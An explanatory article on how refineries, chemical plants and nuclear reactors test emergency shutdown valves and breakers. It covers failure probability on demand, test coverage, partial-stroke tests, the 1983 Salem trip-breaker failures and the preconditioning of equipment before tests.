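# Testing emergency shutdown systems without causing the harm they prevent

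## Why shutdown systems must be tested and why testing them is risky

An emergency shutdown system brings a hazardous plant to a safe state when normal control has failed. Refineries, chemical works, gas terminals and nuclear reactors all have them. In the process industry, a typical system is needed for less than one real emergency a year, and its valves can stay in the same position for years.

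Faults in a shutdown system are hard to detect because the system is normally idle. When a feed pump breaks, the feed stops and an operator notices within minutes. But a shutdown valve normally stands open, so nothing changes if it seizes in that position. The fault shows up only when somebody tests the valve or an emergency requires it to close, and in an emergency it is too late to repair it. Plants therefore test their shutdown systems, but the most convincing test is an actual shutdown, which has its own costs and dangers. Gentler tests leave part of the system unexamined or switch protection off for a time. Process engineers have had to find ways to manage this problem, and anyone who has to verify that a stop command will halt an AI system now faces it too.

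### From rising pressure to a closed valve

Engineers divide a shutdown system into shutdown functions. Each function covers a single hazard and consists of a sensor, a logic unit and a final element, which acts on the process and is usually a valve or a circuit breaker. *An Examination of the Effectiveness of Proof Testing Regimes for Emergency Shutdown Valves* (Kriescher, 2025) describes the hardware in detail, and this section uses a simplified version of one of its examples.

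Suppose someone closes an isolation valve by mistake downstream on a pipeline carrying flammable liquid, and the pressure in the line starts to rise. This is a demand, a real event in which the plant needs the shutdown function. A pressure transmitter measures the rise and sends the reading to the logic unit, usually a programmable controller used only for shutdown. The logic unit compares the reading with a fixed limit, called the trip point. If the pressure exceeds that limit, the unit cuts the current to a solenoid, a small electromagnetic valve on the air supply of the large shutdown valve.

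While current flows, the solenoid lets compressed air into a cylinder, where it pushes on a piston that holds the shutdown valve open against a spring. When the current stops, the solenoid vents the air. The spring then drives the piston back, which turns a ball inside the valve 90 degrees until it blocks the pipe and stops the feed. All of this has to happen within the process safety time, which is the time from the original fault to the rupture or fire that would follow if nothing intervened.

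With this arrangement, a broken cable or a lost air supply also closes the valve, so several of the most common faults move the plant towards a safe state.

### Failures that show and failures that hide

A broken cable closes the valve even though there is no hazard. Reliability engineers call this a spurious trip, and they class a failure that can cause one as safe. A dangerous failure keeps the function from working on a demand, such as when the solenoid does not vent or the valve sticks open. Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues (2010) note in *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems*, a handbook from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, that safe failures usually become apparent at once, while dangerous ones stay hidden until a test or a demand.

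The same physical event can be either a dangerous failure or a safe one. Hauge and colleagues give the example of a valve that loses its hydraulic supply. The loss is dangerous if the valve needs hydraulic power to reach its safe position, but safe if the power only holds it away from that position. A safe failure can still cause a spurious trip, which interrupts production, may force the plant to burn off gas, and requires a restart.

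Modern transmitters and controllers catch some dangerous failures early by checking themselves continuously and raising an alarm when a signal freezes or drifts out of range. Shutdown valves typically have no such diagnostics, as Kriescher points out, which is why so much of the testing literature concerns valves. Dangerous faults that diagnostics miss are called dangerous undetected failures, and a proof test is a periodic test to find them so that they can be repaired.

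Failures also differ in their causes. Random hardware failures come from natural wear, such as a weakened spring or a degraded seal. Systematic failures come from mistakes in specification, software, design, installation or operation, and from stresses that the designers did not foresee. For example, a technician may leave a sensor's isolation valve shut after a job, which cuts the sensor off from the pressure it should measure, or a programmer may set a trip point outside the sensible range. Routine tests can miss some systematic faults. Hauge and colleagues give the example of an actuator with too little force, which closes its valve at every routine test but fails against full process pressure in a real emergency. Replacing worn parts does not fix systematic faults, and a single mistake can disable several redundant components together.

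Specialists disagree about whether to put numbers on systematic failures. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, calls for a calculated probability of random hardware failures but deals with systematic ones mainly through requirements for how the system is designed and managed. Hauge and colleagues think this leaves out too much, because systematic failures can make up most of the total. They argue that predictions excluding these failures are often a tenth or less of the failure rates observed at plants, though they concede that systematic rates are hard to predict and vary from site to site. Excluded failures can still stop a valve from working, so it makes sense to treat a computed probability with some suspicion until one knows which failures it includes.

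### The chance that the valve fails when needed

The standard measure is the probability of failure on demand (PFD), the average chance that the function fails when it is needed. *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, gives the short derivation of the usual formula for a single component.

Suppose dangerous undetected failures arrive at a constant rate λ, and the plant tests the component at a fixed test interval τ. At time t after a test, the chance that the component has already failed is

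PFD(t) = 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small.

This chance climbs in a nearly straight line from zero just after one test to about λτ just before the next. A demand may come at any moment in between, so the average over the interval is what counts:

PFD = (1/τ) ∫₀^τ λt dt = λτ/2.

The average is half the height of the ramp. Lundteigen and Rausand also interpret it as the fraction of time that the component is out of action.

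For numbers, the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) supplies a convenient valve. HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* lists four dangerous ways in which a valve that has to close can fail, with yearly rates: the solenoid fails to vent (0.005), the valve sticks open (0.004), the valve does not fully close or lets fluid past (0.001), and other unknown failures (0.006). The sum is λ = 0.016 a year, or one failure in about 62 years of service. The plant in the example stops only every four years, so τ = 4, and

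PFD = 0.016 × 4 / 2 = 0.032.

The valve would fail on about one demand in 31. The exact exponential formula gives a probability of 0.031, so the approximation slightly overestimates the risk.

Averaged over many such valves, 0.032 comes to about 47 days of lost protection in every four years, and nobody knows which days. The loss is very uneven. Some 94 per cent of the four-year tests would find a working valve, and the other 6 per cent would find one that had failed about two years earlier on average. An operator with one valve could see it pass every test for decades and learn little about its failure rate. At a site with a hundred of them, the operator should expect one or two new hidden failures each year.

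HSE stresses that its rates are illustrative and that nobody should use them for a real design, but they are not unrealistic. Kriescher obtained maintenance records for 130 valves that protect pipelines against overpressure and counted 27 dangerous failures in about 10.4 million valve-hours, or 0.023 a year. The industry databases he compared give rates from roughly 0.002 to 0.022 a year for a complete valve assembly. With a four-year interval, that range alone moves the PFD from about 0.0035 to 0.044, so a second decimal place in any such result means little.

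The formula holds only if the failure rate is constant, repair is quick compared with the test interval, and each test finds every dangerous fault and leaves the component as good as new. Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt (2016), in *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests*, call the assumption that tests reveal everything overly optimistic for many applications. Real tests do fall short of full test coverage, which is the share of dangerous undetected failures that a test reveals. Demands must also be much rarer than tests. HSE gives the rule of thumb that the demand rate multiplied by the test interval should be far below 1; otherwise emergencies, rather than tests, will uncover the faults.

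### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 and IEC 61511, its counterpart for the process industry, define how low a shutdown function's PFD must be using four safety integrity levels (SILs). Engineers choose the level a function must reach after studying the hazard. For functions that face rare demands, the PFD bands are as follows.

| Safety integrity level | Average PFD | Factor by which the function reduces the risk |
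|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The example valve, at 0.032, falls in the band for SIL 1, the least demanding level. If dangerous overpressure threatened the pipeline once in 40 years (a rate chosen only for illustration), the valve would reduce the expected frequency of an accident to about once in 1,250 years.

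The PFD of 0.032 is for the valve alone. A shutdown function fails if its sensor, logic unit or final element fails, so engineers add the three PFDs when the values are small, and the total is higher than 0.032. A PFD in the right band is also not enough to meet the level. Brissaud and Lanternier (2009) explain in *Les probabilités de défaillance comme indicateurs de performance des barrières techniques* that IEC 61508 attaches many qualitative requirements to each level, including some on the system's architecture.

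### The price of finding out

Because the hardware fixes λ, the obvious way to lower λτ/2 is to test more often. The formula omits the cost of a test and the harm it might do, so on its own it would justify closing the valve daily.

Fully closing the valve cuts off the feed, which can shut down a plant that runs continuously. Kriescher cites a cost of about £17,000 for each hour of lost production at a process plant. He assumes a valve test takes four hours, so each test would cost about £68,000 in lost production, plus the technicians' pay. A refinery may have several hundred such valves, though it can test many of them during the same shutdown.

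Stopping a plant for a test costs money, but the greater objection is the danger of starting it again. The US Environmental Protection Agency's 2021 alert, *Risk of Chemical Accidents During Process Startup*, calls startup "a particularly vulnerable time". The CSB, the US board that investigates chemical accidents, considers startups and shutdowns significantly more hazardous than normal operation because they involve many steps that operators seldom carry out. It cites an industry guideline stating that incidents happen five times more often during startup than during normal operation, and a 2010 study of refineries that traced half of all process safety incidents to startups, shutdowns and other infrequent events.

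These figures need care because the guideline dates from 1995 and drew on a 1992 survey of large property losses, and neither figure is specific to shutdowns made for testing. But accidents of the kind it warns about do happen. In 2008 a pesticide unit in Institute, West Virginia, restarted after a long outage in which the company had replaced the control system and a pressure vessel. A runaway reaction burst the vessel and killed two people. CSB investigators found that nobody had tested and calibrated the equipment before the restart, and that the operators had too little training on the new controls. A short stop to exercise a valve disturbs a plant far less than that outage did, but the plant still has to shut down and restart, and it does so sixteen times as often if it tests every quarter instead of every four years.

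Even fully closing the valve does not test the whole function under emergency conditions. That would require exposing the sensor to real overpressure, which means creating the hazard on purpose. Brissaud and Lanternier observe that only a test in a real situation could be considered complete, and that for fire, toxic gas or overpressure, such a test would often cause more danger than it prevented. Some components cannot be tested this way because the test would destroy them. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* gives the example of powder canisters that suppress explosions.

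Testing while the plant runs avoids a planned stop but brings other risks. If a technician trying to move the valve slightly holds the test switch too long, or if the solenoid fails to reset, the valve closes fully and the plant trips without preparation. Some test methods prevent this by blocking the valve mechanically, but a blocked valve cannot respond to a real demand. A technician who forgets to restore the shutdown function after the test introduces a dangerous fault.

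Avoiding tests is also risky. If nobody ever tested the example valve, the chance that it had already failed would reach 15 per cent after ten years and 27 per cent after twenty, even though the plant would look as safe as it did on its first day.

Engineers combine three responses. They test part of the function while the plant runs, for instance with a partial-stroke test, which moves the valve a little way and back. They bypass the function or one of its components, disabling it during the test while other safeguards cover the hazard. They also wait for a stop planned for other reasons, such as maintenance, to run the full test. The valve in HSE's calculation above is tested only during planned stops, so a stuck valve or a jammed solenoid can go unnoticed for up to four years, even though a partial-stroke test would have exposed it.

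## Deciding what a test has to show

A partial-stroke test can reveal a seized valve, but it never fully closes the valve, so it can't show whether the valve would seal. How much that matters depends on the hazard. A small leak may be harmless if the valve only has to stop a tank from overflowing, but deadly if the fluid is a toxic gas. Engineers therefore define the safe action and its limits before choosing the tests.

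### From the safe action to a list of failures

The safe action for the example pipeline valve has three requirements. The valve must start to close when the pressure reaches the trip point. It must finish closing within the process safety time, minus the time the sensor and logic unit need. Once closed, it must leak no more than a stated amount.

*Proof Testing… A key performance indicator for designers and end users* (Green and Bell, 2017) says that a written test procedure must state the expected action, the trip point with its tolerance, the allowed response time and what counts as a pass. Where a set number of sensors must agree before the function acts, which is called voting, technicians should test every voting arrangement. They should also confirm that the valve closes when it loses its signal or air supply. Green and Bell want a senior, experienced person to carry out the draft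 procedure on the plant before anyone adopts it, because a step that looks reasonable on paper may be impossible.

Engineers then list the failures that would prevent the safe action and mark which proposed test would reveal each one. The table shows this for five failures of the example function. Both full strokes take place during a plant stop, and the last column covers only the sensor and logic unit.

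| Failure | Partial stroke | Timed full stroke | Timed full stroke and leak test | Test pressure at the sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck stem | Usually | Yes | Yes | No |
| Slow actuator | Sometimes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Blocked solenoid vent | Yes, if the test works through that solenoid | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition | No |
| Damaged seat | No | No | Yes | No |
| Wrong trip setting | No | No | No | Yes |

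No single test catches all five, and some of the entries marked "yes" depend on how the test is done. The sensor test reveals a wrong trip setting only if the technician compares the result with the limit from the hazard study. If whoever wrote the procedure copied the pass mark from the logic unit's own program, the test will never reveal the error. A timed full stroke during a plant stop can also miss an actuator that is too weak to work against process pressure. In *Partial Stroke Tests*, Nigri, Delle Site and colleagues studied the records of one valve manufacturer. The manufacturer withdrew five rotary valves at the end of 2017 because their actuators could not turn the stem in emergency conditions.

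A test can look complete without checking everything the system must do. Valve Magazine's *Are Your Safety Instrumented Systems Proof Tests Effective?* describes a technician who isolates a pressure sensor from the process, pumps it up past the trip point and watches the valve move. This shows that the sensor, logic and valve respond, but the valve may still leak or, if nobody timed it, may have closed too late. The test also leaves out the small pipe that connects the sensor to the process, which could be blocked.

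### Test coverage

The table shows which failures a test can reveal, but not how common they are. Test coverage is the share of dangerous undetected failures that a test reveals, with each failure weighted by its rate. A test that reveals four out of five kinds of failure may have low coverage if the fifth is the most frequent. Valve Magazine gives typical values of 40 to 90 per cent, and about 70 per cent for a test that only confirms a full stroke.

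Coverage depends on both the test and the equipment. In an example from Valve Magazine, a device has a dangerous failure rate of 100 failures in time (FIT), or 100 failures per billion hours of operation. Its self-checks catch 10 FIT. A manual test reveals 72 of the remaining 90, so the test's coverage is 80 per cent and 18 FIT stay hidden. A similar device has self-checks that catch 90 FIT. The same manual test reveals only 2 of the remaining 10, so its coverage drops to 20 per cent, but this device is safer because only 8 FIT stay hidden.

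Failures that a test misses accumulate until a better test, a replacement or a demand ends their concealment. Suppose a test with coverage C takes place every τ years, and the plant fully tests or replaces the component every T years. Green and Bell give a formula for this case that splits the probability of failure on demand in two:

PFD = Cλτ/2 + (1 − C)λT/2.

For the example valve, λ is 0.016 a year and τ is four years. With perfect tests, its PFD was 0.032. With 70 per cent coverage and replacement after 20 years, the two terms are 0.022 and 0.048, and the PFD is 0.070. Testing every year would cut the first term to 0.006 but leave the second unchanged, for a total of 0.054. More frequent testing does little for a valve whose main problem is failures that the test misses.

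Valve Magazine reports a larger effect for a function with a 25-year life, where assuming perfect tests overstated the risk reduction by a factor of 8.5. That comparison also changed assumptions about maintenance and the length of the test, but coverage probably explains most of the difference, because a yearly test with 70 per cent coverage multiplies a valve's PFD by 0.7 + 0.3 × 25, or 8.2, over 25 years.

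Nigri and colleagues at INAIL, the Italian workplace insurance institute, published figures for three tests carried out one after another. The figures cover one year of results for 9,995 valves with their actuators, all from the same manufacturer. The partial stroke turned the valve stem at least 15 degrees.

| Tests carried out | Failures reported after the added test | Main fault that the added test revealed | Hidden failure rate left | Coverage so far |
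|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial stroke | 62 | Valve did not close: stuck stem or plugged air line | 788 FIT | 60% |
| Full stroke added | 10 | Valve closed late: bent or crimped air line | 597 FIT | 70% |
| Full stroke under operating conditions added | 21 | Valve leaked: seat scarred by chemicals | 196 FIT | 90% |

Each added test mostly revealed a different kind of fault, as the list of failures above would suggest. The partial stroke missed 31 of the 93 reported failures, and the ordinary full stroke also missed 21 of those.

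The percentages are weaker evidence than the counts because the total rate of dangerous undetected failures was estimated, not measured. Nigri and colleagues started from the failures that customers reported in 2017, assumed that half were dangerous, and used the manufacturer's figure that self-checks detect 60 per cent of those. This gives 1,981 FIT of dangerous undetected failures, or about 0.017 a year, close to the rate of the example valve. The three tests together would cover 75 per cent of these failures if 60 per cent of all failures were dangerous, and all of them if 45 per cent were. Other published estimates of partial-stroke coverage also differ widely, so a plant should work out coverage from its own list of failures.

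### Testing a reactor trip in segments

Many plants cannot test a whole shutdown function at once while they are running, so they test it in segments. Reactor trip systems are an example. In a typical pressurised water reactor, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core, and their current passes through two circuit breakers in series. If either breaker opens, the rods fall and the chain reaction stops.

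Technicians can test this chain in three parts. They feed a simulated signal into a sensor channel and check that the channel trips at the right value. They trip different combinations of channels and check that the logic removes the voltage from the breaker's trip device. Finally, they close a bypass breaker around the one being tested so that the reactor keeps running, then remove the voltage and check that the tested breaker opens.

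When a shutdown system is tested in sections, each test has to include the connection to the next section. If the logic test ends at an output terminal and the breaker test begins at the breaker's own terminals, both can pass even if the wire between them is broken. Lochbaum points out in *Post-installation and Post-maintenance Testing* (2014) that successful tests from A to B, B to C and C to D do not always prove that A can reach D.

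Fermi 2, a reactor in Michigan, had such a gap. In July 1994 its owner, Detroit Edison, reviewed the test procedures for the circuit that starts certain cooling pumps. One procedure covered the instruments and logic, another covered the electrical switchgear, and neither covered the conductors that joined them. Further checks found more omissions. For instance, an emergency generator could receive its start signal by several routes, which nobody had tested separately.

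The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) warned plants about incomplete logic tests in five notices between 1988 and 1993. In *Testing of Safety-Related Logic Circuits* (1996), it asked every plant to compare its circuit drawings with its test procedures, line by line. The NRC thought that plants had usually left out only very small portions of a circuit. Most of the circuits worked when tested properly, and the agency knew of no case in which such a gap had disabled a safety system during a real event. But it was concerned that a fault in an untested portion could go undetected for years.

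### The breakers at Salem

Overlapping segments are not enough when two devices do the same job, because a working device can hide a failed one. This happened at Unit 1 of the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey. On 25 February 1983, during startup, the water level in a steam generator fell too low and the protection system sent a trip signal, but neither breaker opened. Operators tripped the reactor by hand about 30 seconds later, according to the NRC's *Bulletin 83-01* (1983).

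The manual trip worked because each breaker had two trip devices. The undervoltage device opens the breaker when its voltage disappears, so it also acts if the power fails. The shunt device opens the breaker when it receives power. Salem's automatic signal went only to the undervoltage devices, whose latches had jammed in both breakers. The manual switch acted on both kinds of device, and the shunt devices opened the breakers.

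A technician who tested a breaker with the manual switch would therefore have seen it open and recorded a pass, even though the automatic route did not work. Three days earlier, on 22 February, both breakers had also failed to open automatically, but an operator pressed the manual switch at almost the same moment, and the reactor shut down. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #106*, the plant's computer data showed the failure, but the staff missed it and restarted the reactor. The NRC fined the owners $850,000, its largest fine at the time.

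Single breakers had already failed in the same way at Salem and at four other plants, and in 1981 the NRC recommended testing the undervoltage and shunt devices independently. Westinghouse, which had designed the trip system, refused in April 1982. Its safety analyses relied only on the undervoltage device, so it saw no benefit in testing the shunt device. It also objected that the test would require a redesign or improvised wiring, either of which could degrade a system of proven reliability.

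Faust Rosa, who headed the NRC branch responsible for instrumentation, replied that nobody could claim proven reliability for a shunt device without testing it separately. He also proposed a test sequence that addresses much of the objection about wiring. The technician removes the fuse that supplies the shunt device and operates the manual switch. If the breaker opens, the undervoltage device has opened it alone. The technician then replaces the fuse, resets the breaker and powers the shunt device from a separate test switch. If the breaker opens again, the shunt device works and the fuse is back in place. Finally, the technician operates the manual switch once more, and a lamp confirms that the switch sends power to the shunt device.

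The incident at Salem weakened Westinghouse's case because the device its analyses relied on had failed, and the one it considered unnecessary to test had stopped the reactor.

On the day of the failure, the NRC told plants with this type of breaker to test the undervoltage device on its own within 24 hours, or at the next shutdown if they could not test it while running. It later required Westinghouse plants to connect the automatic signal to the shunt device too. That gave the automatic trip a second route, but an ordinary automatic trip could now hide a jammed undervoltage device, as manual trips had done before. The NRC's *Technical Specifications for Generic Letter 83-28, Item 4.3* (1985) therefore called for tests that verify each device independently. A plant could keep running for up to 48 hours with one device out of order, because the same test procedure would have shown that the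 other one worked.

NRC staff also noticed that the breaker tests left out the contacts and wiring of the manual switch in the control room. Plants could check these without opening a breaker by measuring the voltage at the breaker's terminals. But an indicator lamp wired in parallel with the switch could supply a voltage of its own, so technicians had to remove the lamp for the reading to be valid.

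Operating experience supports testing the two devices independently. The NRC's *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* (1992) reviewed breaker failures from 1986 to early 1991. (ATWS, "anticipated transient without scram", means a failed automatic shutdown.) It found several cases in which one device had failed, but only one case in which both had failed and the breaker stayed shut. A test that operated both devices together would have passed whenever only one had failed.

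### Recording the first movement

In an emergency, a valve or breaker has to move after months of standing still. Dirt may have settled in it, grease may have dried, and metal surfaces may have begun to stick. Only the first movement of a test starts from this condition, and that movement may change it. Moving a valve can dislodge dirt, as Nigri and colleagues note, so a valve that hesitates on its first stroke may close smoothly on its second.

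Technicians therefore record the result of the first operation, called the as-found result, before they clean, adjust or repair anything. After the work they test again and record the as-left result. The as-found result is evidence about the past interval, particularly whether the function would have worked if a demand had come the day before, whereas the as-left result shows only that the equipment works now. The NRC's order after Salem required plants to test the breakers first, then correct any lapses in cleaning and lubrication, then test again.

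As-found results also feed the failure rates used in every PFD calculation. Green and Bell give the example of 750 devices that ran for ten years and had 14 dangerous failures, or about 0.002 per device per year. If technicians had exercised each device before its test and freed half of the faulty ones, the records would show seven failures and half the rate. An operator who trusted that rate could double the test interval and believe the PFD had stayed the same.

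Nuclear regulators call such treatment preconditioning. The NRC's *Preconditioning of Structures, Systems, and Components Before Determining Operability* (1998), written for its inspectors, defines it as any change to the physical condition of equipment before a required test. Preconditioning is unacceptable if it helps the equipment pass and could mask the equipment's as-found condition, meaning its condition before any such change. At one plant, workers lubricated the stems of four valves before timing the valves' strokes. At another, the test procedure included cleaning and lubricating circuit breakers before the as-found test.

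Preconditioning can happen without any intent to cheat. In one of the NRC's cases, a single hand switch moved two valves, A and B. Technicians operated the switch and timed valve A, closed both valves, then operated the switch again and timed valve B, so valve B's recorded time always came from its second stroke. Scheduling can also precondition equipment. A crew that prepares a diesel generator for one test may turn the engine over with compressed air, which exercises the air-start valves that another crew is about to test. The published coverage table may have a similar flaw, because each full stroke followed a partial stroke that had already loosened the valve.

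The NRC allowed exceptions where starting equipment without preparing it first could injure someone or damage the equipment. One make of diesel engine tended to collect water in its cylinders, which could wreck the engine when it started. Operators were allowed to clear the water first, as long as they still made some starts each year without clearing it. Plants had to evaluate and document such steps in advance. They could also continue routine maintenance if they did not always do it just before the test. For example, a plant that vented trapped gas from a pump every week could continue if it tested the pump at random times in between.

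## Moving a shutdown valve part of the way

A partial-stroke test closes a shutdown valve part of the way, usually 5 to 20 per cent of its travel, then reopens it. Most of the flow continues, so the plant can keep running. The test must stop the valve almost as soon as it starts to move, which is difficult because the valve is designed to close completely.

### From the first check to the abort rule

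Before the example pipeline valve moves, the technician checks the position indicator and the air supply. Low air pressure would not prevent the valve from closing, because the spring closes it, but it could prevent the actuator from reopening it. The plant would then have to run with a partly closed valve. *The Evolution of Valve Automation for Emergency Shutdowns* (Moorehead, 2025) describes a control unit that measures the supply pressure and blocks the test if the pressure is out of range. The technician also needs a baseline record of how the valve moved when it was known to be working properly.

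To start the test, the technician or an automatic device lets air out of the cylinder so that the spring can push the valve towards its closed position. Control Global's *How to eliminate uncertainty, risk when performing partial stroke tests*, by Lawrence Beckman of the equipment company SafePlex Systems, gives typical pressures. The full air supply is 80 pounds per square inch (psi), or about 5.5 bar. The valve begins to move when the pressure falls to 48 psi and is fully closed at 32 psi, a drop of 16 psi. Closing the valve by 15 per cent therefore takes a drop of only 2.4 psi from the pressure at which it begins to move.

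Instruments record how far the valve travels, how long it takes and the pressure at which it starts to move. If this valve once started at 48 psi and now starts at 42 psi, friction has increased and the spring has less force in reserve, even though the valve may still pass the test.

The device then restores the air, and the technician confirms that the valve is fully open again. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, list some faults in the test equipment. If a timer controls the test and fails to start, the valve does not move and the shutdown function still works. If the timer does not reset, the valve closes completely and trips the plant. A faulty position indicator is harder to notice, because it can show normal movement when the valve has hardly moved.

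The procedure also needs an abort rule with limits on time, travel and force. If the valve has not moved within the time limit, the device restores the air and records a failure. If the valve passes its travel limit, the device restores the air immediately. The force limit keeps the spring from twisting a stuck valve's stem beyond its permitted load. If a real demand arrives, the test has to stop and let the valve close.

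Beckman recommends repeating a failed test several times, with the full force of the spring, before concluding that the valve is stuck. He reasons that a valve can fail a gentle test even though it would have closed in an emergency. Extra strokes can help diagnose the fault, but the first stroke remains the as-found result.

### Keeping a small movement small

A sticking valve is the most likely to overshoot. Suppose the valve in Beckman's example does not move at 48 psi or at any pressure above 40 psi. If travel varies linearly with pressure, 40 psi corresponds to a half-closed valve, so once the valve breaks free, the spring will drive it towards that position. It can travel far past 15 per cent before the air returns. Small valves move fast enough to overshoot even without sticking, and large ones can keep moving under their own momentum.

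Plants limit the movement in three main ways, and the choice also determines which components the test exercises.

| Method | Components exercised | Can the valve close on a real demand during the test? | How the test can trip the plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical travel stop | Actuator and valve, plus the solenoid if the test vents air through it | Not while the stop is engaged | The stop is missing, loose or wrongly set |
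| Timed solenoid pulse | Solenoid, actuator and valve | Yes | The pulse lasts too long, the valve jumps, or the solenoid does not reset |
| Smart positioner | Actuator and valve, but usually not the solenoid | Yes, if a separate solenoid can vent the actuator | A sticking valve jumps, or the positioner fails and releases the air |

The simplest mechanical stop is a collar or jammer that a technician fits to the valve assembly. It's cheap and makes overshoot very unlikely, but it disables the shutdown function during the test. Some actuators have a second set of pistons that moves built-in stops into place. Beckman prefers these because the spring can push with full force while the stops hold the valve at 85 per cent open. He also insists that a partial stroke must never disable the shutdown function. Built-in stops meet that condition only if they withdraw when a demand arrives, so the plant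 has to test their withdrawal too.

For a solenoid pulse, the technician or a timer cuts the current to the solenoid and restores it as soon as the valve has moved far enough. This tests the same air path that an emergency would use. Kriescher notes that redundant solenoids can keep the valve from closing fully if one solenoid fails to reset. Moorehead's employer, Westlock Controls, sells a device that measures the valve's overshoot in a baseline test and corrects for it. If the valve normally overshoots by 3 per cent, the device can restore the current at 12 per cent to stop the valve at 15 per cent. The correction does not work for a valve that sticks and then breaks free, because that valve no longer behaves as it did in the baseline test.

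A smart positioner is an electronic controller that moves the valve to a chosen position by adjusting the air pressure. It releases the air slowly, which Emerson, a maker of these controllers, presents as a way to exercise the valve with little disturbance to the process. Beckman objects that a positioner's small ports may need several minutes to vent a large actuator, so the test can time out before a healthy valve moves. He and Moorehead also argue that the test can leave the solenoid untested. Both work for companies with other products to promote, but this point follows from the air path. If the positioner releases the air through its own ports, the solenoid never has to vent. The plant then needs a separate solenoid pulse, and Moorehead warns that nothing in the positioner prevents the valve from overshooting during that pulse.

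A positioner can also fail between tests and close the valve by releasing its air. Control and Instrumentation's *What is Partial Stroke Testing?* says this adds to the plant's rate of spurious trips. It also describes an advantage of placing the solenoid between the positioner and the actuator, where it can close the valve whatever the positioner is doing.

### What partial strokes do to the PFD

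A partial stroke reveals a fraction c, called the coverage, of a valve's dangerous undetected failures. If these failures occur at a total rate λ, those that a partial stroke reveals occur at the rate cλ. The rest occur at the rate (1 − c)λ and stay hidden until a full test. Let τp be the interval between partial tests and τf the interval between full tests, and assume that every full test reveals all failures and every repair is quick.

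At time t after a full test, with the last partial stroke at time s, the chance that the valve has a hidden failure is approximately

PFD(t) = cλ(t − s) + (1 − c)λt.

The first term drops to zero after each partial stroke and climbs to cλτp before the next. The second term keeps climbing until the full test, when it reaches (1 − c)λτf. Each term averages half its peak, which gives the earlier formula for imperfect tests with the full test in place of replacement:

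PFD ≈ cλτp/2 + (1 − c)λτf/2.

HSE applies this to the example valve. A partial stroke reveals a solenoid that does not vent (0.005 a year) and a valve that sticks open (0.004 a year), which together make 0.009. The other 0.007 a year consists of leaks, incomplete closure and unknown failures. With a partial stroke every three months and a full test every four years,

PFD = 0.009 × 0.25/2 + 0.007 × 4/2 = 0.0011 + 0.014 = 0.015.

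Without partial strokes, the PFD was 0.032, so the quarterly tests cut it by more than half. Almost all of the remaining risk comes from failures that partial strokes cannot detect. If the plant did a partial stroke every hour, the first term would nearly vanish, but the PFD would still be 0.014. One partial stroke a year would lower the PFD to 0.0185, three quarters of the way from 0.032 to that minimum.

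The floor is above 0.01, the upper limit for SIL 2, so this valve can't reach SIL 2 with full tests four years apart, however often the plant partially strokes it. With quarterly partial strokes, it would need a full test at least every two and a half years.

The test method changes the result more than the test frequency does. Suppose the plant instead uses a positioner that moves the valve by the same small amount but leaves the solenoid untested. The partial stroke then reveals only the failures that make the valve stick, at 0.004 a year, so coverage drops from 56 to 25 per cent. The PFD with quarterly tests becomes 0.0005 + 0.024, or 0.0245.

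Redundant equipment can gain far more from partial tests because several components have to fail before protection is lost. Brissaud, Barros and Bérenguer (2010), in *Probability of Failure of Safety-Critical Systems Subject to Partial Tests*, calculate this for a group of six oxygen sensors. Any two can detect a hazard, so five must fail to disable the group. Partial tests reveal only 42 per cent of sensor failures, but running three partial tests between yearly full tests reduces the group's PFD from 0.0103 to 0.0021.

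### Where coverage figures come from

The floor depends on coverage, which the plant usually has to estimate. In the most common approach, failure-mode analysis, the plant lists the failures and the tests that reveal them, then gives each failure a rate or a share of the total.

HSE's example counts each failure as either revealed or not revealed by a partial stroke, and it assumes that a partial stroke reveals none of the "other unknown failures". If it revealed half of them, coverage would rise to 75 per cent and the PFD would fall to 0.0095, which is inside the SIL 2 band. The level the valve appears to meet would then depend on a guess about failures that nobody has identified.

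Rausand and Lundteigen treat a partial stroke as able to reveal some types of failure only part of the time. Their worked example combines each type's share of failures, based on an industry database, with experts' judgments of how well a partial stroke reveals that type.

| Failure | Share of dangerous undetected failures | Chance that a partial stroke reveals it | Contribution to coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
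| Valve does not start to move | 32% | 100% | 32% |
| Valve starts but does not reach its end position | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Valve starts late | 16% | 100% | 16% |
| Valve takes too long to close | 24% | 70% | 17% |
| Valve leaks when closed | 20% | 0% | 0% |

The contributions add up to 65 per cent. Rausand and Lundteigen then multiply this by a second factor for how far the plant can trust the test result, based on ten questions such as whether someone has defined a pass, whether the plant measures actual stem travel and whether anyone has analysed faults in the test equipment. Their example plant scores 0.89, which reduces coverage to 58 per cent. A "no" still earns about half the credit, so a plant that answered "no" to every question would score about 0.5 and have 32 per cent coverage. The credits are a matter of judgment, but the method does give a careless test less coverage than a careful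 one on the same valve.

The 70 per cent in the table is also a judgment, and Kriescher's thesis shows how much such a number can matter. He assumed that a partial stroke reveals 70 per cent of failures to close, because about 70 per cent of those in two sets of maintenance records involved a valve stuck open and the rest involved a valve that did not close fully. He used 80 per cent for valves that close late, giving 50 for measuring the early part of the stroke and adding 30 because a valve that covers the first fifth on time will probably finish.

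The mechanical argument for that extra credit is that the type of actuator in Kriescher's study exerts its greatest turning force at the beginning and end of the stroke, and that designers normally specify 1.5 to 2 times the force the valve needs. But a partial stroke provides no direct evidence about damage near the closed position. When Kriescher lowered both assumptions to 50 per cent, one of his methods gave coverage of 36 to 44 per cent, compared with 54 to 80 per cent under the original assumptions for the same sets of component data.

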